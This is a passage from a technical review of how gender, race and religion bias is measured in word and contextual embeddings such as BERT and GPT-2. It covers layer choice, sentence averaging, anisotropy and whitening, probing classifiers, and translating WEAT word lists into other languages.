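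A tiny difference in scores can also change which layer ranks best. With 500,000 sentences, BERT-large scored 0.5114 on SimLex-999 at layer 1 and 0.5116 at layer 6, so layer 6's lead there means little. Layer 6 is still a good choice because, with the same number of sentences, it beat word2vec and GloVe on all four datasets.

### Why the upper layers need more sentences

Bommasani and colleagues explain the upward shift by variance. A word's vectors differ more between sentences in the upper layers, so an average over a few sentences is less reliable there. A simple model makes the size of this effect easier to see. Suppose a word's vector is the sum of a stable part of length 1 and a part of length s that points in a random direction in each sentence. Averaging n sentences leaves the stable part unchanged and shrinks the other to a length of about s/√n. Two averages made from different sets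 of n sentences then have a cosine of about

1 / (1 + s²/n)

If s = 1, as it might be in a lower layer, the cosine is 0.83 with 5 sentences and 0.95 with 20. If s = 3, as it might be in an upper layer, the cosine is 0.36 with 5 sentences and 0.69 with 20, and it takes 500 sentences to reach 0.98.

Researchers have mostly settled on a few dozen sentences per word. Vulić and colleagues gained very little by going from 10 sentences to 100. Bommasani and colleagues used 20 for their bias measurements after finding similar results with 50 and 100. These findings may not apply to the top layer. Vulić and colleagues got their best results from averages that drew mainly on the lower layers, and Bommasani and colleagues don't say at which layers they compared 20 sentences with 50 and 100. Ono and colleagues used the final layer with at most 20 sentences per word, the combination that is most concerning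 under the simple model. Splitting the sentences in half and running WEAT on each half would show whether 20 is enough.

A test on aggregated embeddings also measures something different from CEAT, which averages effect sizes instead of vectors. Averaging the vectors first removes most of the variation between sentences from the denominator of d. In the example with four names, sentence noise had lowered d to about 1.1, and averaging the vectors from 20 sentences per name would bring it back to about 1.5. However, an aggregated embedding merges a word's senses, as a static embedding does.

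### Four definitions of bias

Bommasani and colleagues measured bias by gender (male and female), religion (Christianity and Islam) and race (white, Hispanic and Asian, represented by surnames such as *Harris*, *Castillo* and *Wong*). They used four definitions of bias from earlier work to measure how a list of professions and a list of adjectives relate to these groups. Here w is a profession or adjective, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors of the words for two groups.

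- *Gender direction* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016): the mean of |cos(w, g)|. The direction g is the first principal component of the differences between paired words such as *he* and *she*, meaning the direction in which those differences vary most.
- *Difference of distances* (Garg and colleagues, 2018): the mean of | ‖w − μ₁‖ − ‖w − μ₂‖ |, the gap between the word's straight-line distances to the two groups.
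- *Difference of cosines* (also Garg and colleagues): the mean of |cos(w, μ₁) − cos(w, μ₂)|.
- *Average cosine* (Manzini and colleagues, 2019): the mean of |cos(w, a)| over every word a in every group.

Only the last definition works for three groups, so it is the only one they applied to race.

Bommasani and colleagues added the absolute values to the last three definitions. In Garg and colleagues' measures, these keep opposite biases from cancelling out. Without them, a list with *programmer* leaning male and *homemaker* leaning equally female would score zero. But the scores no longer show direction, so a model that linked women with programming and men with homemaking would get the same score as one with the usual stereotypes.

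These definitions count some correct knowledge as bias. The list of professions includes *actress*, *waitress*, *businessman* and *nun*, and a model gets a higher bias score for placing *actress* closer to the female words than to the male ones.

### How measured bias changes with the layer

Bommasani and colleagues reported every valid combination of model, layer, social attribute, definition and word list, 3,542 in all. Measured bias varied widely between layers, and the definitions disagreed about which layers were more biased. In BERT-base, the patterns were:

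| Definition | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | rises to a peak at the second-to-last layer | rises from layer 2 to layer 8 |
| Difference of distances | high at the bottom and top, lower in between | falls from layer 2 to layer 8 |
| Difference of cosines | about the same in most layers | roughly constant |

A researcher who wanted the layer with less religious bias would choose layer 2 under the first definition and layer 8 under the second. Using a different word list changed the scores but had little effect on the pattern across layers.

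Part of this disagreement comes from how the measures are defined. The average cosine doesn't compare the groups. If *lawyer* had a cosine of 0.85 with every male and female word, it would score 0.85, although it leans towards neither gender. Anisotropy would therefore make the score rise towards the upper layers even without any bias. The difference of distances depends on the vectors' lengths, which can change from layer to layer. Bommasani and colleagues note that when they scaled all vectors to the same length, the relative results reliably agreed with those for the difference of cosines.

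The difference of cosines, the definition closest to WEAT, thus varies least with the layer. This is somewhat reassuring for users of WEAT, but its effect size d could still vary, because the same difference gives a higher d in a layer where the associations are less spread out.

A comparison between models shows the same conflict. These are the gender scores for professions, taken from the layer a quarter of the way up each transformer (layer 3 of 12 or layer 6 of 24):

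| Model | Gender direction | Difference of distances | Difference of cosines | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.080 | 0.35 | 0.074 | 0.20 |
| BERT-base | 0.074 | 0.37 | 0.031 | 0.32 |
| BERT-large | 0.052 | 0.64 | 0.046 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.493 | 25.87 | 0.018 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.041 | 0.29 | 0.008 | 0.85 |
| XLNet-base | 0.084 | 1.10 | 0.061 | 0.34 |

RoBERTa-base is the least biased of these models under three definitions and the most biased under the fourth. GPT-2's score of 25.87 probably results from its very long vectors. Bommasani and colleagues also distrust the gender direction, because in most of the transformer embeddings it captured less than 35% of the variation between the paired words.

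BERT-base and BERT-large were trained on the same text, but their bias varied across layers in very different ways under every definition of bias. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the training text alone doesn't determine bias, and that the architecture, the training procedure or the random starting values must also affect it. Researchers therefore can't simply reuse a layer chosen for one model when they measure another, even a larger version of the same model.

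They did not run the test of names against career and family. For BERT, Tan and Celis, Kurita and colleagues, and Guo and Caliskan all took their scores on that test from the top layer, so their results don't show how scores differ in lower layers. Running the test at all 13 levels would take little compute, since a single pass through the model produces the vectors for every level.

### Averaging vectors and averaging scores

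"Averaging over layers" can mean two things. One is to average a word's vectors from several layers and compute a single effect size, as Vulić and colleagues' method would require. The other is to compute an effect size at each layer and average those, as *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* does. The results can be very different, because layers with longer vectors count for more in an average of vectors, while all layers count equally in an average of effect sizes.

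Take a model with two layers and two-dimensional vectors. In both layers, the career words point along the first axis and the family words along the second. John and Paul share one vector, and Amy and Joan share another:

| | John and Paul | Amy and Joan | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.73 |
| Layer 2 | (6, 8) | (8, 6) | −1.73 |
| Average of the vectors | (3.4, 4.3) | (4.3, 3.4) | −1.73 |

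Layer 1 contains the stereotype and layer 2 its reverse, with effect sizes of 1.73 and −1.73, the largest possible for four names. These average to 0. Averaging the vectors instead gives an effect size of −1.73, the same as layer 2 alone, because the vectors in layer 2 are ten times as long. Scaling all vectors to length 1 before averaging gives the two layers equal weight. All four names then end up at (0.7, 0.7), so there is no difference between them to measure.

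This problem should be smaller in BERT than in GPT-2. BERT rescales its vectors at the end of every layer, whereas each layer of GPT-2 adds its result to a running total, and the vectors tend to grow.

Averaging bias scores across layers can hide where the bias is. An average of 0.3 over twelve layers could mean 0.3 in every layer, or 1.2 in three layers and 0 in the other nine. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* trained copies of BERT further on Wikipedia sentences altered either to follow gender stereotypes or to reverse them. The average effect size on science, arts and gender was 0.93 for the copies trained on stereotypical sentences and −0.75 for those trained on reversed ones. The weights that best distinguished the two kinds of copy were mainly in the last layers, so the lower layers may have differed much less than these averages suggest.

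### Where classifiers find gender and stereotypes

Another way to compare layers is probing, which means training a small classifier to recover a piece of information from a layer's vectors. If the classifier succeeds on examples it hasn't seen, the layer contains that information in some form. Three probing studies of BERT each reached a different conclusion about where gender information is.

In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) wrote two sentences that differed only in eleven gendered words, such as *queen* and *king*, and used the differences between the vectors to find a gender direction in each layer of BERT-base. In every layer, a word's position along this direction was a good guide to whether the word was female or male, for words such as *ballerina* and *barman*. The directions in the higher layers were also similar to the one in layer 0, so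 much of BERT's gender information seems to come from its input embeddings.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su, 2024) places gender bias at the fifth layer. Its classifier used the vectors of pronouns that referred to people in various occupations, with labels based on US labour statistics. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) found that the last layer scored highest in every model tested. The score measures how much the vectors help to compress a list of gender labels, and it is higher when a classifier can learn the labels from few examples. By this measure, BERT-base had no gender information in its first layers, while BERT-large had a lot from the start.

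The first two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Layer 0 can already contain the fact that a ballerina is a woman, but a pronoun's vector contains information about the plumber it refers to only after attention has added it. The last two findings are harder to reconcile, though their different measures may explain some of the disagreement.

In larger models, most studies locate stereotypes in the middle and later layers. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Mediator*, gave the 32-layer LLaMA-2-Chat 7B unfinished sentences such as "The violence was carried out by a" and trained classifiers to predict, from each layer's activity, which social groups the model would name next. Accuracy generally rose with depth but usually dipped in the last two layers. For physical appearance, the nine best layers were all between 19 and 30. However, the classifiers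 predicted the model's own output, which should be easier from layers close to the output, whether or not the stereotype originates there.

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that classifiers could detect stereotypes in three multilingual models from about layer 8, well before the layers that drive the output. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that neurons linked to bias concentrate in the deeper layers. In GPT-2, by contrast, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) found the 200 attention features most strongly linked to stereotypes in all twelve layers, with the largest number (30) in the first.

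The extraction method affects these results too. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained probes to predict 58 properties of words, such as how pleasant or concrete people find them, from the word vectors of ten models. They presented each word alone, in a template, or in 50 natural sentences, averaging the vectors across sentences. When words were presented alone, their vectors held less information about these properties overall, and that information peaked in later layers. Changing the method made about as much difference as changing the model.

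They also subtracted the score each probe achieved with shuffled human ratings. After this correction, the last layer was never the best for any property in any model. In the five BERT-type models, the best layer was in the last fifth of the stack in 7% of cases with the correction and 30% without it. How much information the upper layers appear to hold therefore depends partly on the scoring method.

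### Why a classifier can find what cosines miss

A layer in which a classifier easily recovers gender can still give a WEAT score near zero. A classifier learns which dimensions to use and can ignore the rest, while a cosine takes in all of them, and the largest numbers have the most influence. Suppose the vectors at some layer have three dimensions:

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | Association with career over family |
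|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Paul | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.58 |
| Amy | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.58 |
| Joan | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.66 |
| career words | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | |
| family words | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | |

The third dimension separates the men's names from the women's perfectly. It also reflects the stereotype, because the career words are on the men's side and the family words are on the women's. But the first two dimensions, which are unrelated to gender here, make John and Paul differ far more from each other than men's names differ from women's on average, so the effect size is only 0.12.

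Gender can also be easy to recover from vectors that contain no stereotype. If the career and family words in this example had the same value in the third dimension, a classifier would still sort the names perfectly, but d would be exactly 0. That WEAT score would be correct, because encoding Amy as a woman's name is not a bias.

Yarrabelly and colleagues cite earlier work by Gonen and Goldberg on static vectors after researchers had removed gender bias from them. Professions were no longer closer to *man* than to *woman*, or the reverse, but those with the same stereotype still clustered together, so the bias could be recovered. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) compared stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT and GPT and found that WEAT's effect size did not reliably track how well the individual associations separated the two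 groups. It concludes that WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but is a poor measure of its size.

Classifiers can find patterns that mean nothing. In 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate any eight of sixteen names from the other eight, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore need to test the classifier on new words and compare its results with those from shuffled labels.

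The layer where a probe performs best isn't necessarily the right one for an association test. A control test, such as the one for flowers and insects, is a better guide because it also uses cosine similarity. Researchers could run the control at every layer and choose a layer before looking at any scores for career and family.

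## Correcting for vectors that all point the same way

In the upper layers of many transformers, even the vectors of unrelated words point in nearly the same direction. This tendency, called anisotropy, is usually measured as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors, which would be close to 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. Ono and colleagues measured 0.059 for word2vec, 0.192 for GloVe, 0.821 for BERT's last layer and 0.997 for GPT-2's. A cosine similarity of 0.98 between *Amy* and *wedding* would therefore be unusually high in GloVe but below average in GPT-2's last layer.

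WEAT uses only the differences between cosines, so high cosines don't necessarily distort its results. To find out how much anisotropy matters, Ono and colleagues removed it from seven models and repeated the ten original WEAT tests. Of the 70 results, 22 gained or lost statistical significance. In the test of male and female names against career and family words, the scores changed, but no model's result gained or lost significance.

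### When a shared direction changes the score

Suppose that the vectors have two dimensions, with a single career word at (1, 0) and a single family word at (0, 1):

| Name | Vector | Association with career over family |
|---|---|---|
| John | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.68 |
| Paul | (0.60, 0.80) | −0.20 |
| Amy | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.20 |
| Joan | (0.28, 0.96) | −0.68 |

The effect size d is 0.83. Adding a third number, 3, to all six vectors turns John into (0.96, 0.28, 3) and the career word into (1, 0, 3). The cosines between names and attribute words ranged from 0.28 to 0.96 before the change and range from 0.93 to 1.00 after it. Every association is a tenth of what it was, but d is still 0.83 because it doesn't depend on the scale of the associations.

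The effect size changes if the third number differs between the word sets. If it is 3 for the career word and the men's names, but 1 for the family word and the women's names, the effect size rises to 1.33. If the names' values are swapped, so that the men's names have 1 and the women's have 3, the effect size falls to −0.22. The first two numbers, which contain all the information about careers and families in this example, stay the same throughout.

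In this example, the score changes much only if both the names and the attribute words differ. If only the family word has a 1, d stays at 0.83, and if only the women's names do, d is 0.79. In a real model, both the names and the attribute words could easily differ. For instance, if the third number reflected how common a word is, and both the men's names and the career words were more common, the measured association between men and careers would partly be an association between common words.

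### Looking at the cosines behind the score

A researcher can check for this problem by reporting the cosines as well as d. In *ML-EAT*, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) proposed a test with three levels of detail. The first level is WEAT's usual effect size. The second is a separate effect size for each target group, which shows whether men's names lean towards career words on their own or only in comparison with women's names. The third is the mean and standard deviation of the cosines for each of the four pairings of a target group with an attribute group.

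In the example with four names, the third level would give 0.78 for men with career and 0.54 for men with family before the extra dimension is added, and 0.978 and 0.954 afterward. The effect size would be 0.83 both before and after, so the anisotropy would be visible only at the third level.

According to Ono and colleagues, Wolfe and colleagues found cosines close to 1 between arbitrary pairs of words in the smallest GPT-2. Models with such high cosines can have low or high bias scores. Before any correction, Ono and colleagues measured a career and family bias score of 0.30 for GPT-2, but 1.44 for RoBERTa, which has an average cosine of 0.954. The third level of ML-EAT can therefore indicate that a score may be unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low.

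### A few very large dimensions

The shared direction often comes from very few of a model's 768 dimensions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine between two vectors x and y into each dimension's contribution. Because a dot product is a sum, dimension i contributes xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖). They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles.

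In BERT's layer 11, one dimension accounted for 88% of the average cosine, and in two layers of XLNet, one dimension accounted for more than 99%. In word2vec and GloVe, no dimension contributed more than about 10%. The dominant dimension in XLNet's last layer had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel call such dimensions "rogue".

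A dimension that is large but the same for every word resembles the 3 in the example, and it does little harm. The damage comes from dimensions that are large and also vary between words. To look for these, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension and measured how well the remaining ones predicted the original cosines. The table gives r², the share of the variation in the cosines that the other dimensions can explain:

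| Model and layer | Top dimension removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 0 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| word2vec | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In BERT's layer 11, but not in layer 0, removing one of the 768 dimensions almost completely changes which tokens count as similar. A WEAT score from layer 11 therefore depends heavily on how the target and attribute words happen to differ in that dimension.

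Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the predictions, which makes their dominance a bigger problem. The mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. These rogue dimensions were strongly correlated with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, neither of which should affect a measure of stereotypes.

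Estimates of anisotropy also depend on what researchers sample. In Timkey and van Schijndel's study, BERT's two most anisotropic layers were 10 and 11, with average cosines of 0.396 and 0.506, so its last layer can't have been above 0.396. Ono and colleagues got 0.821 for the last layer. One possible reason for the difference is that Timkey and van Schijndel compared single tokens. Averaging vectors over several tokens or sentences preserves what they share and removes some of their differences, which raises the cosines between the averaged vectors.

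### How whitening works

Timkey and van Schijndel's correction is to standardize each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, cosines matched human judgments of word similarity more closely, and the upper layers no longer looked much worse than the lower ones.

Ono and colleagues used a more thorough correction called ZCA whitening (for "zero-phase component analysis"). It also removes correlations between dimensions, so that the vectors vary equally in every direction and not just along every axis. Each vector x becomes

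z = W(x − μ), with W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ

μ is the average of a large reference sample of vectors. The columns of U are the directions along which the sample varies independently (the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix), and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each one. I is the identity matrix, and ε = 0.001 prevents division by a number close to zero. Multiplying by W therefore divides each vector's component along each of these directions by roughly the sample's standard deviation along it.

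The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a reference sample. For transformers, Ono and colleagues drew up to 100,000 sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For static models, they drew up to 100,000 words from the vocabulary.
2. Compute μ and W from the sample. This needs doing only once per model.
3. Subtract μ from the vector of each target and attribute word, and multiply the result by W.
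4. Run WEAT as usual on the new vectors.

Suppose, for example, that word vectors have two uncorrelated dimensions, the first with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the second with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two words with vectors (60, 1) and (60, −1) have a cosine of 0.999. Whitening turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Before whitening, the large values in the first dimension kept the cosine near 1 even though the words differed in the second.

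Many transformations can equalize the variance in this way. Ono and colleagues chose ZCA because it moves the vectors the least on average, and so should preserve as much of the original structure as possible.

### Seventy results before and after

Ono and colleagues tested two static models, three ordinary transformers and two SimCSE models, which are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that tends to spread their vectors apart. For all the transformers, they used aggregated embeddings from the last layer, averaged over up to 20 sentences per word. They used a smaller GloVe table than Caliskan and colleagues had, with 100 dimensions and trained on 6 billion tokens, which is probably why its career and family score starts at 1.72 instead of 1.81.

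| Model | Average cosine, before | Average cosine, after | d, career and family, before | d, career and family, after | Tests that changed significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 | 1.89 | 1.81 | 3 of 10 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1 of 10 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 5 of 10 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 1.44 | 1.17 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 5 of 10 |
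| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.001 | 1.55 | 1.12 | 4 of 10 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.001 | 1.61 | 0.99 | 3 of 10 |

The career and family result is significant in every model except GPT-2, both before and after whitening. For BERT, whitening matters much less than the earlier choices. It changed the score by 0.22, while switching from the [CLS] vector to the name's own vector changed it by 1.41 in Tan and Celis's experiment.

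More anisotropic models didn't consistently have more changed results. RoBERTa is more anisotropic than BERT but had one changed result, while BERT had five. Word2vec, the least anisotropic model, had three. The example with four names suggests that the size of a shared component matters less than whether it differs between the word sets. The average cosine doesn't measure this difference.

Other tests changed more than career and family. This table gives d before and after whitening for the static models and ordinary transformers:

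| Test | word2vec | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.54 → 1.32 | 1.17 → 1.18 | 0.69 → 1.10 | 0.87 → 1.26 | 0.25 → 1.13 |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.63 → 1.03 | 1.30 → 1.16 | 0.34 → 1.11 | 0.11 → 0.81 | −0.87 → 1.05 |
| Names by race, 32 per group | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.95 → 0.24 | 0.55 → −0.30 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 1.24 → 0.57 |
| Names by race, 16 per group | 1.31 → 0.78 | 1.32 → 0.81 | 1.19 → 0.31 | 0.32 → 0.51 | 0.94 → −0.33 |
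| Math, arts and gender | 0.97 → 0.09 | 1.28 → 1.27 | 1.54 → 1.51 | 0.03 → 0.68 | −0.58 → 0.69 |
| Science, arts and gender | 1.14 → 0.59 | 1.09 → 0.94 | 0.48 → 1.15 | −0.28 → 0.50 | −0.54 → 0.81 |

Across all seven models, 12 results stopped being significant and 10 became significant. Eight of the 12 losses were on tests of European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, including all three of BERT's race results. Four of the 10 gains were on the two control tests, flowers and instruments. Another was on GPT-2's test of mental and physical diseases, where the association of mental illness with words for temporary things rose from −0.01 to 1.55.

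The largest shift came in GPT-2's test of instruments and weapons, where whitening reversed an implausible result. The original effect size of −0.87 counts as "not significant" only because WEAT's p-value is one-sided. With p = 0.9993, a test for the opposite effect would have found a highly significant link between weapons and pleasantness.

Counting only changes in significance understates how much the scores moved. Ono and colleagues add seven results that stayed significant but shifted by more than 0.5, for a total of 29 out of 70. That total leaves out results that were not significant either before or after the correction, however far they moved. GPT-2's score on science and arts went from −0.54 to 0.81 but still counts as stable, because its new p-value was 0.0525. Six such results shifted by more than 0.5, so half of the 70 results changed either in significance or by more than 0.5.

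### The case for and against whitened scores

Ono and colleagues argue that whitened vectors are the better basis for WEAT because their cosines agree more closely with human judgments of similarity. They tested this on two word datasets that Bommasani and colleagues had also used, and on STS-B, which contains pairs of sentences with human ratings. The table gives the Spearman correlations before and after whitening:

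| Model | WS353 (words) | SimLex-999 (words) | STS-B (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.441 → 0.469 | 0.707 → 0.684 |
| GloVe | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.297 → 0.380 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| BERT | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| RoBERTa | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| GPT-2 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.536 → 0.545 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
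| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.436 → 0.407 | 0.845 → 0.811 |

Whitening greatly improved GPT-2's word scores. The original cosines had a correlation of only 0.097 with how similar people find the words, so an uncorrected WEAT score from this layer is close to worthless. BERT and RoBERTa also improved clearly on words. The lower sentence scores for BERT, word2vec and the SimCSE models show that whitening can discard useful information, but they matter less here because WEAT compares words.

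Whitening also improved the control test results overall. The number of flower and instrument results that were significant in the expected direction rose from 10 of 14 to 13. The exception is SimCSE-RoBERTa, whose score on instruments and weapons fell from 1.47 to 0.15. Whitening removed a correct result in that case, and there was no sign in the word-similarity scores that the model needed correcting.

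Neither kind of evidence bears directly on the social tests. Unlike the controls, those tests have no known answer for how strongly a model "really" associates African American names with unpleasantness. Ono and colleagues didn't compare the whitened scores with people's implicit associations or with how the models behave in use.

The similarity datasets also consist mainly of ordinary words. According to Wolfe and Caliskan, more than 90% of the words in WS353 and SimLex-999 are single tokens in GPT-2. Good results on these words are weak evidence about the vectors for rare first names, which the race tests depend on.

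One plausible reading of the lost race results is that the original scores were inflated. The European American names are generally more common than the African American names, and earlier work cited by Wolfe and Caliskan found that the dominant directions in static vectors are related to frequency. Whitening shrinks those directions, so it could have removed an effect of frequency that looked like prejudice. Subwords can't be the whole explanation, because word2vec and GloVe don't use them and their scores fell too.

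The other explanation is that whitening removed some of the prejudice. Whitening shrinks every direction with high variance, whether or not the direction is meaningful. If the names used by different ethnic groups occur in very different kinds of text, the direction that separates them may have high variance, and whitening would then shrink it. Ono and colleagues say that the mechanism isn't clear from their results. Repeating the race tests with names of equal frequency would help distinguish between the two explanations.

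The word2vec results are another reason for caution. Its vectors had an average cosine of 0.059, so there was hardly any anisotropy to correct, and whitening barely changed its similarity scores. But whitening reduced its bias score on math, arts and gender from 0.97 to 0.09. It would be hard to justify dismissing the original score as an artefact and accepting the whitened one as correct.

The result may also depend on the reference sample. Ono and colleagues used only WikiText-103 and one value of ε, and they list both as limitations. A sample of Reddit comments would give different variances and therefore a different W. For the transformers, the vectors under test were also averages over up to 20 sentences, while the reference vectors were not. A direction that varies a lot between sentences but little between such averages would be shrunk more than the test requires.

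A different correction gives partly conflicting results for GPT-2. Wolfe and Caliskan found that eight dimensions make up more than 80% of the length of the model's top-layer vectors. They subtracted the average vector and removed the eight directions of greatest variance entirely, which raised the correlation with human ratings of pleasantness from 0.32 to 0.76 for words in the template "This is _". This correction made eight of the ten WEAT scores more stereotyped. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, four of GPT-2's ten scores became less stereotyped, so the two studies disagree about the direction of change on at least two tests. The studies also used different sentences, so the corrections may not be the only cause. Wolfe and Caliskan add that some scores, especially those for names, vary with the number of directions removed.

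Ono and colleagues recommend reporting whitened scores alongside the original ones. This is sensible, and running a control test on both sets of vectors makes the comparison more useful. The controls give a clear reason to prefer the whitened scores for GPT-2, but they favour the original scores for SimCSE-RoBERTa.

### Learning a direction for pleasantness

Another option is to leave the vectors as they are and replace the cosine. Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of WEAT's 25 pleasant words from those of its 25 unpleasant words. The classifier, a support vector machine, looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The direction u at right angles to this boundary then serves as a scale of pleasantness, and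 a word with vector v has the score

S(v, u) = (v · u) / (u · u)

A component that is the same in every vector adds the same amount to every score, so subtracting one group's average from another's removes it. The score also isn't divided by the length of v, which one very large dimension can dominate. The classifier, like the probes described earlier, can give such a dimension little weight.

To check the method, Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues correlated the scores of 399 words with people's ratings of how pleasant the words are. They compared this with the usual cosine method in every layer of five models:

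| Model | Learned direction, top layer | Cosine, top layer | Cosine, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 24 layers | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.82 (layer 12) |
| ALBERT | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.85 (layer 1) |
| T5 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.85 (layer 4) |
| RoBERTa | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.58 (layer 5) |
| XLNet | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.74 (layer 0) |

The learned direction did better than the cosine in the top layer of every model. But in every model, the cosine in its best layer did at least as well as the learned direction in the top layer. A researcher who can choose the layer can therefore get much the same benefit by using a lower one, without training a classifier.

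Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues needed the top layer to measure how a sentence changes the vector for *person*. They wrote 4,096 phrases ending in this word, each describing someone by 12 characteristics, such as age, weight, social class and sex. For each characteristic, they compared the 2,048 phrases containing one word (such as *affluent*) with the same phrases containing its opposite (*destitute*). The effect size is the difference in the average pleasantness of *person* between the two sets, divided by the standard deviation over all the phrases. Averaged over the five models, the effect size was 0.60 in favour of *cisgender* over *transgender*, 0.48 for *affluent* over *destitute* and 0.42 for *heterosexual* over *homosexual*.

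The word under test is always *person* and only its context changes, which solves a problem with names. However, one of the 12 comparisons works as a control, and two models fail it. A smart person should come out as more pleasant than a stupid one, but the effect size was 0.02 in ALBERT and −0.01 in T5. T5 had the best top-layer correlation of the five models on single words, so a direction that works for single words may not work for *person* at the end of a long list of adjectives. This makes it hard to trust T5's score of −0.93 for *male* over *female*, which would mean that women come out as much more pleasant than men.

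Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues did not test names against career and family. Adapting their method would mean learning a direction from only eight career words and eight family words. The classifier could separate so few words by an irrelevant difference, such as how common they are or whether they are plural. A pleasantness direction can be checked against published ratings for hundreds of words, but a researcher would first have to collect such ratings for career and family.

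## Applying the choices in languages other than English

Outside English, the extraction method can change the direction of a bias score as well as its size. *Global Voices, Local Biases* compared ten methods, nine for transformers and one for fastText, in 24 languages. On the Tagalog version of the math, arts and gender test, the ten scores ranged from −0.65 to 0.84. In *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings*, Puttick, Ikae and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies and concluded that translating English word lists or templates is often not enough to detect bias in another language.

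### Subwords, phrases and translated lists

English BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Multilingual BERT has 110,000 for 104 languages, and XLM-R has 250,000 for 100, according to España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño. Languages can share tokens, but most still have far fewer useful ones than English has in BERT, so the tokenizers split their words into more pieces. The choice between using the first subword's vector and averaging the vectors of all subwords therefore affects many more words than in English.

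Some English words also become phrases in translation, especially in Vietnamese and Thai. *Wedding*, one of the family words in the career and family test, is *đám cưới* in Vietnamese, and *funeral* is *đám tang*. A method that takes the first subword at layer 0 would give both phrases the same vector. If a static table has no row for either phrase, the measurer has to average the vectors of the separate words.

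Translation can change the lists in other ways. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño point out that the Spanish weapons list translates *blade* as *hoja*, which also means a sheet of paper, and that *fiddle* and *violin* both become *violín*. They asked native speakers to write their own lists of flowers, insects, instruments, weapons, and pleasant and unpleasant words, and used 82 sets in nine languages. Scores differed less between languages with these lists than with one translated list per language, so some apparent differences between languages probably come from the word lists. Word choice also matters within a language. With three of the five American lists, a static English model's flowers and insects score was compatible with no association.

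For *Global Voices, Local Biases*, native speakers corrected Google's translations and added up to five words per category from their own language. Their versions usually gave larger effect sizes than the machine translations, including on all six tests in Korean. The researchers conclude that human translation is better for measuring bias, which is plausible, but larger effect sizes don't prove it. In one German test, however, a gender bias that was significant with Google's translation was no longer significant with the human translation and the added words.

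### Grammatical gender

In Spanish, French and many other languages, every noun has a grammatical gender, and the articles and adjectives around it have to match. A model that learns these patterns may place feminine nouns closer to women's names because of grammar alone. In the career and family test, for example, the Spanish words *oficina* (office), *carrera* (career) and *corporación* (corporation) are feminine, while *hogar* (home), *matrimonio* (marriage) and *primos* (cousins) are masculine. Grammar would then place women's names closer to the career words and men's names closer to the family words, which could hide a stereotype that the model had learned.

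Bleached templates don't solve this problem, because the article often reveals the gender and can affect the noun's vector. Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues give the German examples "Dies ist ein Freund" and "Dies ist eine Freundin", which both mean "This is a friend". Native speakers also told them that many of their template sentences sounded unnatural.

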